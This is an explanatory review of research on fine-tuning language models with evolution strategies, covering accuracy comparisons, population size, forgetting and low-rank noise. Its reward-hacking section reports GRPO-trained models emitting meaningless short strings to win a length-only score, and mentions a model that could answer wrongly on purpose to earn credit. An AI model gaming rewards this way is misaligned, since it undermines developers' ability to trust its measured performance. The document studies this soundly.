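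Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, brought the method to deep learning in 2017. They trained small networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their main contribution was a way to spread the work over many machines. Each machine had the others' random seeds and could reconstruct their noise, so the machines had to exchange only scores. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. On Atari, ES did better than a standard reinforcement learning method in 23 games and worse in 28.

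Few researchers expected this to work for language models. Theory suggested that the number of trials would grow with the number of weights. A 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues found that the difficulty of searching over weights grows with the square of their number. Researchers who tried evolution on language models usually avoided evolving the full set of weights. According to Qiu and colleagues, one team tuned only 325 parameters in a model's last layer and another tuned up to 1,600 in an add-on module. A third evolved about 9.5 million weights, with worse results than ordinary training.

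MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an exception. It fine-tunes a language model directly in weight space with a single noise direction per update. It scores the model twice, and the difference between the two scores determines how far to move along that direction, as in the (6, 6) example above. MeZO was meant to save memory, and by Qiu's account it did, but it performed no better than existing methods. It trained on examples with known answers, while Qiu's team trained on scores for whole answers and compared their results with reinforcement learning.

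Qiu and colleagues presented their work at the ICML conference in 2026 and called it the first successful use of ES to fine-tune all the weights of a language model with billions of parameters. Whether it was the first depends on whether MeZO counts as an evolution strategy. The small population is more surprising, because earlier projects had used thousands of copies for much smaller networks.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

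Each of the 30 scores is based on a copy's answers to many problems. In a later experiment, also with 30 copies, every copy answered 200 questions, so each update used 6,000 answers. The extra answers make the scores more accurate, but the update still combines only 30 random directions in a space with billions of dimensions.

Salimans and colleagues had already argued that difficulty depends on how many independent things the training has to get right, not on the number of weights. Suppose a model predicts a number from a list of inputs, with one weight per input. If the developer adds a second copy of every input, each with its own weight, the number of weights doubles but the problem is no harder. ES behaves exactly as before if the developer suitably reduces the noise and the learning rate.

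Researchers call this number the intrinsic dimension. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that it is very low for common pretrained models. They described the changes to a model with far fewer numbers than it has weights, and tuning only those numbers worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They wanted to explain why ordinary fine-tuning works with only hundreds or thousands of examples, but their finding also helps explain why evolution strategies can work with small populations.

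In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for ES. The team, which includes three of the researchers behind Qiu's paper, proposes that the score curves sharply in only a few directions in weight space and is nearly flat in all the others. If only ten directions matter, a copy's score depends on how far its noise moves it in each of those ten. The chance that the noise improves the score is then the same for a model with a million weights as for one with a billion.

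To test this, they made 240 noisy copies of each of four Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and scored them on three tasks. They then calculated how much the best of N randomly chosen copies would improve on the original. The improvement levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies on every task, and the larger models did not need more copies than the smaller ones.

The levelling off is weak evidence by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the best of a growing sample almost always improves more and more slowly, and ES averages over its copies instead of picking the best. The comparison between model sizes is more informative, because under the old theory the required population should have grown about fourteenfold. But Liang's team did not measure the curvature. The noise also had to be small enough, since with too much, even the best of 30 copies could be worse than the original.

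Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculated what happens in the flat directions. There the scores contain no information, so each update is a random step, and the steps add up to a random walk. The expected squared distance from the starting weights after T rounds is:

α² × T × d / N

where d is the number of weights. For a model with 4 billion weights, a learning rate of 0.00075, 100 rounds and 30 copies, this gives a distance of about 87. They measured 87.3. GRPO moved the same model a distance of only 1.0 and reached similar accuracy.

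Nearly all the movement in ES is therefore random. If the score changes linearly with the weights, at most about one part in 125 million of an update's squared length lies along the gradient in a model of this size. ES still works because the useful part points in roughly the same direction each time, while the random parts largely cancel out. Over 100 rounds, steps in the same direction add up to 100 times the length of one step, while random steps add up to only about 10 times. The random part also has little effect on the trained task. When Hoy's team mixed the final ES and GRPO weights in various proportions, accuracy did not collapse at any mix.

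The random part can do some harm. In the same experiments, this drift changed the model's behaviour on other tasks more than GRPO did. It can also hurt the trained task. Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 mathematics problems with populations of 10, 20 and 30. The score rose, peaked and then fell, although the settings stayed the same. Their explanation is that training uses up the gains in the few steep directions early on, while random movement in the nearly flat ones keeps accumulating. GRPO showed a similar pattern. A larger population or a smaller noise scale reduces the noise, and a developer can also stop training near the peak.

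### How common better models are near a pretrained one

If good directions are common, a developer might find better models by guessing. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this on Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They define the solution density as the probability that random noise improves the model's score by at least a chosen margin:

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

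Here s is the score, m is the margin and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The density increased steadily with model size for every margin tested. Small models were in a "needle-in-a-haystack" regime, where improvements are so rare that a search needs the gradient or some other guide. Large models were surrounded by a "thicket" of improvements.

Most of these improvements are specialised. When the researchers scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, the copies that did best on one task often did worse on others. This pattern was stronger in larger models.

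The finding led to a training method called RandOpt, which makes thousands of noisy copies of a model, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. It makes no successive updates. With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat GRPO and ES on models with up to 8 billion weights, but after training, it needs to run 50 models to answer each question. Part of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

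A small experiment suggests where thickets come from. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to predict the next point on a curve, then added noise to its weights. Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different noise produced different plausible continuations, and some fitted the test curve well. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already predicted the straight test line almost perfectly, so noise could not improve it. Random search thus depends on thorough and varied pretraining, which developers do by backpropagation.

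Thickets do not surround every model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes at several noise scales and checked the best 20 on fresh questions. On school mathematics, this found improved versions of 12 out of 18 models. In a wider comparison of 72 combinations of model and behaviour, the search succeeded more often when a wider region of weight space produced the behaviour. Its success rate was zero for the narrowest quarter of regions and 17% for the widest. Three behaviours could not be reached in any model.

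ES depends less on luck than random guessing does, because it can learn even when every copy scores worse than the original. But both methods need noise that changes the score. If a model fails every version of a task whatever noise is added, all copies score zero and ES has no score differences to learn from.

### A noisy gradient or a different goal?

Researchers disagree about whether ES is just an inefficient way to calculate a gradient. If it is, ES with enough copies should produce much the same models as backpropagation. If it optimizes a different objective, the resulting models could be qualitatively different.

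This disagreement depends largely on the noise scale, σ. Suppose a model has one weight w and its score is w³. The true slope is 3w². The average score over noisy copies is w³ + 3σ²w, which has a slope of 3w² + 3σ². With σ = 0.1 the slope is off by 0.03, and halving the noise cuts the error to a quarter. In a large model with d weights, such errors can add up, and for scores with cubic terms like this one, the total error can grow in proportion to σ²d.

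Sarkar and colleagues prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, as the number of weights d grows, the expected ES update converges to the true gradient if the noise size σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A noise vector with d entries of typical size σ has a length of about σ√d, which goes to zero under this condition. All the copies then lie close to the original, and any smooth surface looks like a flat slope from close up. If σ shrinks at the rate 1/√d, the update also picks up effects of the surface's curvature. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit for some score functions.

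The theorem only partly describes what happens in practice. It concerns the average over infinitely many copies, so a population of 30 still has random error. It also gives a rate, not a safe noise scale for a particular model, and Qiu and colleagues used the same noise scale for models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights. The theorem also assumes that the score is smooth close to the starting weights. With greedy decoding, the number of correct answers stays constant until some answer flips, so the score's true gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the noise were vanishingly small, all copies would score the same and the model would learn nothing. The noise in Qiu's experiments must have been large enough to flip some answers, so training followed the gradient of the averaged score.

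In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue that this averaging makes ES look for a neighbourhood whose points score well on average, whereas ordinary gradient methods look for one point with a high score. In one test, the score depended on two numbers. It was zero in a small hole and highest on a ring around it. With a noise scale of 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole. The model itself scored zero there, but its noisy copies had their highest average score because most of them landed on the ring. With a noise scale of 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as a gradient method did.

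In another test by Lehman's team, a strip with zero score separated the starting point from a better region. ES with large noise crossed the strip because some copies landed on the far side, and it stayed where it was if there was nothing better beyond. A gradient method got stuck at the strip. With momentum, which kept it moving in its previous direction, it crossed, but it also moved into the zero-score area when there was nothing better beyond.

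They found the same tendency in networks with about 167,000 weights that controlled a simulated humanoid. They took ten networks trained by ES, ten by a genetic algorithm and ten by a gradient-based method, all with similar scores, and added noise to each network's weights 1,000 times. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance. The test favoured ES because it used noise of the same size as in ES training, but their argument is that training with this noise makes networks robust to it.

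The two positions are compatible, because Lehman and colleagues accept that ES imitates a gradient method if the noise is small enough, and the theorem covers only noise that shrinks quickly. For language models, it is an open question whether a noise scale of around 0.001 is small enough.

Hoy and colleagues model ES as a gradient signal plus a random walk, which predicts how far the weights move to within about 4%. The model also explains why the ES and GRPO updates are almost at right angles, without assuming that the methods have different goals. But the random walk makes up almost all of that distance, so the match is weak evidence about which gradient the small useful part follows. Qiu and colleagues favour Lehman's view. They suggest that ES is less prone to exploiting flaws in the score because a trick that works for one set of weights rarely works for all the nearby ones. They also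 think that averaging over noisy weights smooths a jagged score better than GRPO can, but they say this still needs direct evidence.

GRPO also smooths the score. Salimans and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning methods of this type do this by choosing actions at random. A language model's actions are the tokens it generates, so GRPO improves the average score over the different answers that one model might give, while ES improves the average over slightly different models.

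## How well do evolution strategies fine-tune language models?

Evolution strategies (ES) usually improve a language model on the task used to score it. Researchers disagree about whether ES does this better than reinforcement learning. The first large comparison favoured ES on every model tested. Most of the researchers who ran it work at Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company. Researchers elsewhere have since found more mixed results.

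### Countdown with seven models

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, using the same ES settings for every model. They compared ES with five versions of reinforcement learning: PPO (an older method), GRPO with 8 and with 30 answers per prompt, a second implementation of GRPO, and a revised version called Dr. GRPO. For these baselines, they tried several settings on each model and kept the best, so they tuned reinforcement learning more than ES.

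| Model | Before training (%) | Best reinforcement learning (%) | ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest on all seven models, by between 0.9 and 16.7 percentage points. But results also varied between the two implementations of GRPO used as baselines. On the smallest Qwen model, one reached at most 0.5% and the other reached 13.0%. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, they reached 14.8% and 27.8%. On both models, the gap between the two implementations was larger than the gap between ES and the best baseline.

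### Comparisons by other teams

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026) repeated the Countdown experiment on two of the same models. They used the ES code from the original study and GRPO from a public software library. They trained on 200 examples and reported each method's highest accuracy.

| Countdown accuracy (%) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
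|---|---|---|
| ES, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 16.8 |
| Best reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues | 31.0 | 14.9 |
| ES, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 15.2 |
| GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 37.6 |

For the Llama model, the two teams got similar results with ES, but the Berkeley team's GRPO score was more than twice the other team's, so their disagreement comes from the GRPO baseline. For the Qwen model, the Berkeley team got much higher scores with both methods, so the teams must have trained or tested it differently.

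Abdi's team also trained both models on three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, and ES scored higher in the other by 1.4. The team's paper, *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, published by the ACL conference in July 2026, describes ES as within 3–4 points of GRPO. That is roughly right for mathematics but leaves out the 22-point gap on Countdown with Llama.

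Hoy and colleagues got better results with ES. They trained Qwen3-4B, a newer model, on four tasks separately and tuned the settings of both methods:

| Task | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | ES, 100 rounds (%) | ES, 300 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

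With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, the two methods were practically equal on Countdown, at 37.4% for ES and 37.8% for GRPO.

In a third comparison, GRPO did better than ES. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the same amount of computation for both methods. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 70.3% to 78.1%, while ES raised it to 73.2%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 77.7% to 84.7% with GRPO and to 81.6% with ES. Qwen2.5-7B started at 91.8%, which left little room for improvement. GRPO raised its accuracy to 92.3%, while ES lowered it to 91.0%.

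ES leads by at most 5.2 points in these independent comparisons. It is therefore competitive with GRPO, but the evidence does not show that it generally trains a more accurate model.

### The number of copies and the size of the noise

ES would be less useful than these scores suggest if it worked only with carefully chosen settings. Ba's team varied the number of noisy copies per round. After 300 rounds on GSM8K, a model with 0.5 billion weights had a training score of 0.494 with 16 copies and 0.529 with 64. A model with 3 billion weights scored 0.900 and 0.903. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger models do not need more copies, although a model that already scores 0.9 has less room to improve. With only eight copies, the smallest model's score fell during training.

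The population size needed also depends on the kind of score. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that a population of one is enough when the score measures the probability the model gives to a known correct answer, but that training often needs about 30 when the score only records right or wrong. They attribute this gap largely to how the score is designed and normalised, because right-or-wrong scores often tie.

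The noise must be large enough to reveal differences between the copies, even if it damages all of them. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and 4×4 Sudoku. Partway through training, almost every copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving.

Suppose the noise lowers every copy's score by about 10 points, while a good direction adds 1 point and a bad direction subtracts 1. The copies then score 9 or 11 points below the original. Subtracting the average score leaves +1 and −1, which is enough to compute the update. The noise lowers every score by nearly the same amount because random noise vectors in billions of dimensions have almost the same length.

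Dailey's team also tried noise at a tenth and a quarter of the usual scale on Sudoku. Some copies then did better than the original, but training made much less progress. In another test, they moved the model a small step towards only the best of the 30 copies, which worked, but not as well as combining all 30.

### Mathematics benchmarks and puzzles

Countdown is a narrow task, so Qiu's team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder mathematics problems. They compared three saved versions from ES training with three public models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning:

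| Test | Before (%) | Reinforcement learning, three models (%) | ES, three saved versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 6.7–33.3 | 20.0–33.3 |
| Minerva Math | 8.8 | 27.6–30.5 | 32.0–33.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.5 | 40.0–44.4 | 39.7–41.2 |
| AMC | 43.4 | 42.2–62.7 | 54.2–62.7 |
| MATH500 | 53.0 | 78.0–80.6 | 76.6–80.6 |

ES beat all three public models only on Minerva Math. The best public model averaged 49.6% over the five tests, and the best ES version averaged 48.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ES scores on it differ by at most four problems. The public models benefited from much more refinement, though one of them used different training data. Qiu and colleagues call the ES results competitive, which is fair.

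ES produced larger improvements on two puzzles. On ARC-AGI, where a model must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, ES raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.2% to 29.5%. On Sudoku, it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight model from 2.5% to 69.5%. These results show that ES can teach a model a task at which it almost always fails, but the main results compare the scores only with those of the same models before fine-tuning, not with those of models trained by reinforcement learning.

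### Reward hacking and variation between runs

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. To test for this, Qiu's team trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers, using a score based only on length, not correctness.

Some models trained with GRPO hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. In this experiment, the hacking occurred when the penalty was absent or very weak. The ES models were trained without this penalty, and none of them hacked the reward in this way.

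The models tuned with ES also changed less than those tuned with GRPO. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if two models assign identical probabilities to every token. One ES setting reached a score of 0.889 with a divergence of 0.27, while a GRPO setting with a similar score, 0.881, had a divergence of 1.38.

Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation besides averaging over nearby weights. GRPO samples every token at random, so each long answer contains many chances to hit on a symbol that happens to score well, while an ES copy is random only in its weights.

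This evidence covers only one model and one loophole. In *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, an online forum discussion, a commenter accepts that large noise favours broad regions of good weights but doubts that this generally reduces reward hacking. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used ES and still took precautions against reward hacking. A model rewarded only for judging its knowledge correctly could have given wrong answers on purpose and then said that it did not know, so the paper added a reward for correct answers.

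ES results also varied less from run to run. Over four runs of the short-answer experiment, the standard deviation of the score was 0.004 and 0.008 for the two ES settings, and 0.038 and 0.062 for the two GRPO settings without hacking. The paper reports that GRPO varied 15.5 times as much, which compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. The least variable GRPO setting varied about five times as much as the most variable ES setting.

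Hoy and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three runs on Countdown. ES reached 74.5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and GRPO reached 69.2% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. But some of the variation must come from the testing, because scores for the same untrained model also varied more in the GRPO runs. On mathematics, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.0 points in the GRPO runs and 0.35 points in the ES runs.

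### Do models forget more after ES training?

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already had. Abdi's team trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO.

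Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and spread of the weight changes ES makes. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. ES changed nearly all of the weights, while GRPO left around 95% of them almost unchanged. The evidence on forgetting comes from one model, one new task and one older ability, a limitation the researchers partly acknowledge.

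Hoy's team also found more forgetting with ES, but not on every test. They trained Qwen3-4B on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES rounds for each. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES raised accuracy from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%.

Models trained with ES also got worse at the tasks they learned first. Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% right after ES training to 64.9% after the three later tasks, averaged over three runs. With GRPO, it went from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell further with ES, from 37.4% to 20.3%, while GRPO ended at 40.3%. Hoy and colleagues had switched off the penalty that keeps a GRPO-trained model close to the original, so GRPO did not need it to avoid this forgetting.

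They compared the directions of the two weight changes. A small step from the original weights in the GRPO direction was enough for the model to learn the task, while the ES direction required a much longer step. Moving in the ES direction lowered scores on tests of other abilities about as much as moving in a random direction. Moving the same distance in the GRPO direction lowered them more, but GRPO moves the weights only about a hundredth as far as ES does.

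Cognizant's researchers replied in May 2026 with *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues). They tracked several abilities during training and found that losses were often temporary. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8% over the first 300 rounds and then recovered completely. But over three runs it finished 8.2 points lower on average, so a developer cannot count on the recovery. GRPO also caused forgetting in some cases, most clearly when a model trained on logic problems got worse at school mathematics. Across all the models and tasks they compared, the median change in earlier abilities was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

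If the forgetting comes from random drift, more copies should reduce it. Schweighofer's team tested this on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B. They also tried pulling the weights slightly back towards their original values after each round, which added only 1–2% to the running time:

| Method | Gain on Countdown (points) | Average change in six other abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 copies | 45.3 | −5.2 |
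| ES, 128 copies | 48.6 | −0.6 |
| ES, 256 copies | 48.4 | +0.3 |
| ES, 30 copies, pulled back | 43.8–44.3 | −0.9 to −1.0 |

Both remedies removed most of the forgetting with little or no loss of performance on the new task. Even with 256 copies, the weights moved more than ten times as far as with GRPO. The distance the weights moved therefore cannot alone explain the forgetting.

Ba and colleagues similarly found that ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. When they restored the original value of every weight that had changed by 0.0015 or less, which was 78–93% of the changed weights, accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same. They also did not find broad forgetting. After training on GSM8K, the three models' average accuracy on five other tasks changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points.

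Ba's team suspects that the Berkeley model had overfitted its 200 training examples. Random drift explains Schweighofer's results better, because those experiments also used 200 examples, yet the forgetting nearly disappeared with more copies. Either way, forgetting is a risk of particular training settings, and developers can reduce it.

None of these comparisons shows how fine-tuning affects a model's safety training. Qiu's team expects ES to preserve a model's ethical guardrails better than reinforcement learning does, because ES carries a lower risk of reward hacking. But random drift could weaken refusals just as it weakens general knowledge, and Schweighofer and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

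### Results with several attempts per problem

So far, accuracy has meant the share of problems a model solves with one answer. When solutions are easy to check, a developer can instead ask for many answers and keep any that works. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

Reinforcement learning often improves the first answer but makes the answers more alike, so extra attempts help less. Ba's team measured both effects. The first three rows show averages over six tests after training on GSM8K, and the last row shows an average over four tests after training on harder mathematics:

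| Model | One answer: before / GRPO / ES (%) | 32 answers: before / GRPO / ES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

For all four models, GRPO did better with one answer and ES did better with 32. Most of the differences were small. With 32 answers, three of the four models did worse after GRPO training than before it.

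Part of the explanation may be that ES learns from a varied group of copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 10% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. If each answers once, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 55%. If a single model with their average success rate of 30% answers twice, the chance is 51%. Ba and colleagues prove that such variety never lowers this chance. But training ends with a single model, and their proof that this model benefits assumes that the update preserves enough of the group's advantage.

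In a larger study, *Beyond the Best Guess* (August 2026), researchers at Cognizant trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and sampled up to 128 answers per problem. On GSM8K, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two answers per problem and did better with more. With enough answers, the untrained version of some models also overtook the version trained by reinforcement learning, but it never overtook the ES version.

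A simple objection is that ES might preserve variety only because it changes the model less. To check this, the researchers counted the problems that each method gained and lost compared with the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Test | Gained: ES / reinforcement learning | Lost: ES / reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 / 3 | 3 / 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 / 33 | 15 / 49 |
| Minerva Math | 22 / 16 | 6 / 40 |

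Weaker training cannot fully explain why ES lost fewer problems than reinforcement learning, because ES also gained more. On more than a quarter of the problems that reinforcement learning lost, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, while the wrong answers with ES were more varied.

This matters even when nobody can check the answers, because a developer can take the most common answer from many attempts. ES also did better than reinforcement learning when answers were chosen this way, once there were enough of them. In the comparisons on harder mathematics, including those using models with 14 and 32 billion weights, the reinforcement learning models were public releases from other teams. They are respectable baselines, but the two methods did not use identical training set-ups.

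A developer can also use one method after the other. Ba's team trained the DeepSeek model with ES for the first half of training and GRPO for the second. The model scored 52.3% with one answer, close to GRPO alone, and 79.2% with 32 answers, slightly better than ES alone. The same sequence worked badly for Llama-3.2-3B, whose score with 32 answers fell below the untrained model's.

### Training models to judge their own knowledge

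In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, a model answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for answering correctly and one point for correctly saying whether it knows, so a wrong answer still earns a point if the model says it doesn't know.

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B claimed to know the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, so its claims were almost useless. After ES training, the figures were 71% and 31%. The paper summarises this gap as d′, which is zero if the claims are no better than chance and about 1 for moderate ability. Qwen2.5-3B's d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The other four models in the study, with up to 7 billion weights, ended between 0.89 and 0.94.

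For comparison, the large commercial models GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 without special training. They have far more knowledge, but they overstate it. GPT 5.2 responded that it knew the answer to about 77% of the questions it got wrong.

The improvement carried over from the training questions to other sets of questions and other languages. The researchers also taught models invented facts before the ES training. After ES training, the models were better at judging their knowledge of these facts, although the training contained no questions about them.

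Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the trivia questions rose from 36% to 51%, but the model is unlikely to have learned that many new facts from a score. It probably also learned to answer in the expected form, which may explain some of the gain. Reinforcement learning may be able to achieve the goal too, at least in part, since it can also use scores that have no gradient.

### Model sizes and commercial use

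The largest model in these studies has 32 billion weights, and the largest in the experiments on forgetting has 7 billion. All the models have openly available weights. Nearly all the tasks have short answers that a program can check, such as a number, a puzzle solution or the name of a city. The researchers did not test ES on the long software and research tasks that frontier models carry out in late 2026.

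Qwen2.5-7B answered 50% of the trivia questions before ES training and 61% after it. The three commercial models in the same study answered 85–93%, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. It is therefore still unknown whether ES would improve a frontier model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning.

There is also little sign of commercial use so far. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) presents the lab's follow-up work as four research papers and names no released product. One paper adapts ES to quantised models, which save memory by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Ordinary backpropagation does not work directly on such weights, so this version of ES could let a company keep training a model in the compressed form it already serves to customers.

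## How far do evolution strategies scale, and can they train a model from scratch?

Researchers have used evolution strategies (ES) to fine-tune language models with up to 32 billion weights. The language models they have successfully trained from scratch this way are much smaller. Fine-tuning can work with 30 noisy copies of the model per round, but training from scratch seems to need thousands or more, and until recently testing that many was very slow.

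### Why large populations are slow

A graphics processor does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second but reads only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it must do about 300 operations per byte read to run at full speed.

Ordinary inference achieves this by processing many inputs together, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for the whole batch. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a batch of 324 is enough.

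This stops working if every input in the batch goes through a different noisy copy. The chip then has to fetch a separate number for each weight of each copy. Each number is two bytes and is used for only one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does at most one operation per byte it fetches. Its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, however large the batch is.

Qiu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing few copies on hundreds of problems each, so that the chip could reuse each copy's weights. This approach does not help a developer who wants thousands of different copies.

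### Noise from two thin matrices

To solve this, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere introduced a method called EGGROLL, which builds each copy's noise from far fewer random numbers. They described it in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, published in November 2025 and revised in 2026.

The weights of a layer form a table, or matrix, M. Plain ES draws a separate random number for every entry of M. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A and B, and multiplies them to get the noise:

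E = (1/√r) × ABᵀ

The rank, r, is the number of columns in A and B, and the raised T means rows and columns are swapped. With r = 1, A has one number per output of the layer, B has one per input, and each entry of E is the product of a number from A and a number from B. An 8,192-by-8,192 layer then needs 16,384 random numbers per copy instead of 67 million.

The chip never has to build the noisy weights. For an input u and a noise scale σ, the output of the noisy layer is:

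u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

The first term is the output of the original layer. All copies share M, so one large multiplication computes this term for the whole population, as in ordinary inference. The second term is each copy's own correction. With r = 1, uB is a single number, and the chip multiplies A by it.

For example, suppose M has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the input u is (1, 2), and the noise scale is 0.1. One copy has A = (1, −1) and B = (2, 1). The original layer gives (5, 11). For this copy, uB is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the correction is 0.1 × 4 × (1, −1) = (0.4, −0.4), so the output is (5.4, 10.6). Adding the noise to the weights first gives the rows (1.2, 2.1) and (2.8, 3.9), which produce the same output. In an 8,192-wide layer, the corrections add about 0.03% to the arithmetic.

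Rank-one noise is very restricted because every row of E is a multiple of the same row. The update avoids this restriction because it sums different noise from many copies. With N copies, the update to an m-by-n matrix has rank min(Nr, m, n), so 8,192 copies are enough for a full-rank update in the 8,192-wide layer.

In a speed test on a simple linear model of that width, EGGROLL reached 91% of the speed of pure batch inference, about a hundred times as fast as plain ES. The researchers generated the noise in advance, and generating it during training takes extra time. The hundredfold gain also applies only when each input has its own noise. Qiu's method was already much faster than plain ES run that way because it reuses each copy.

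### Does simpler noise make training worse?

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, tested the method independently at Purdue University. They calculated that for a matrix 4,096 wide, rank-one noise gives the update 0.098% more random error than ordinary noise does. In fine-tuning experiments, rank-eight noise gave no reliable improvement over rank one and made each round take 12–25% longer. The noise scale mattered far more than the rank, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average score by 70–100% in two small models.

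Kaya and Hashemi also constructed a theoretical score for which rank-one noise pushes the weights away from the best point, even with infinitely many copies. This requires noise large enough that the score curves in complicated ways over the range the noise covers. In two blocks of a real language model, the average over 8,192 noise directions closely matched the direction of the gradient from backpropagation (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). This supports the view that ES is a noisy gradient method, but each block had only 256 weights, and the score was the smooth next-token error, not a count of right answers.

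Their improved version, LOO-ROLL, changes 37 lines of code. EGGROLL uses mirrored sampling, so each noise pattern and its opposite take two evaluations. LOO-ROLL tests each pattern once and compares its score with the average of the other copies. In the same running time, it did much better:

| Model | Test | EGGROLL (%) | LOO-ROLL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 38.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 65.9 | 80.0 |
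| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 71.2 | 79.1 |
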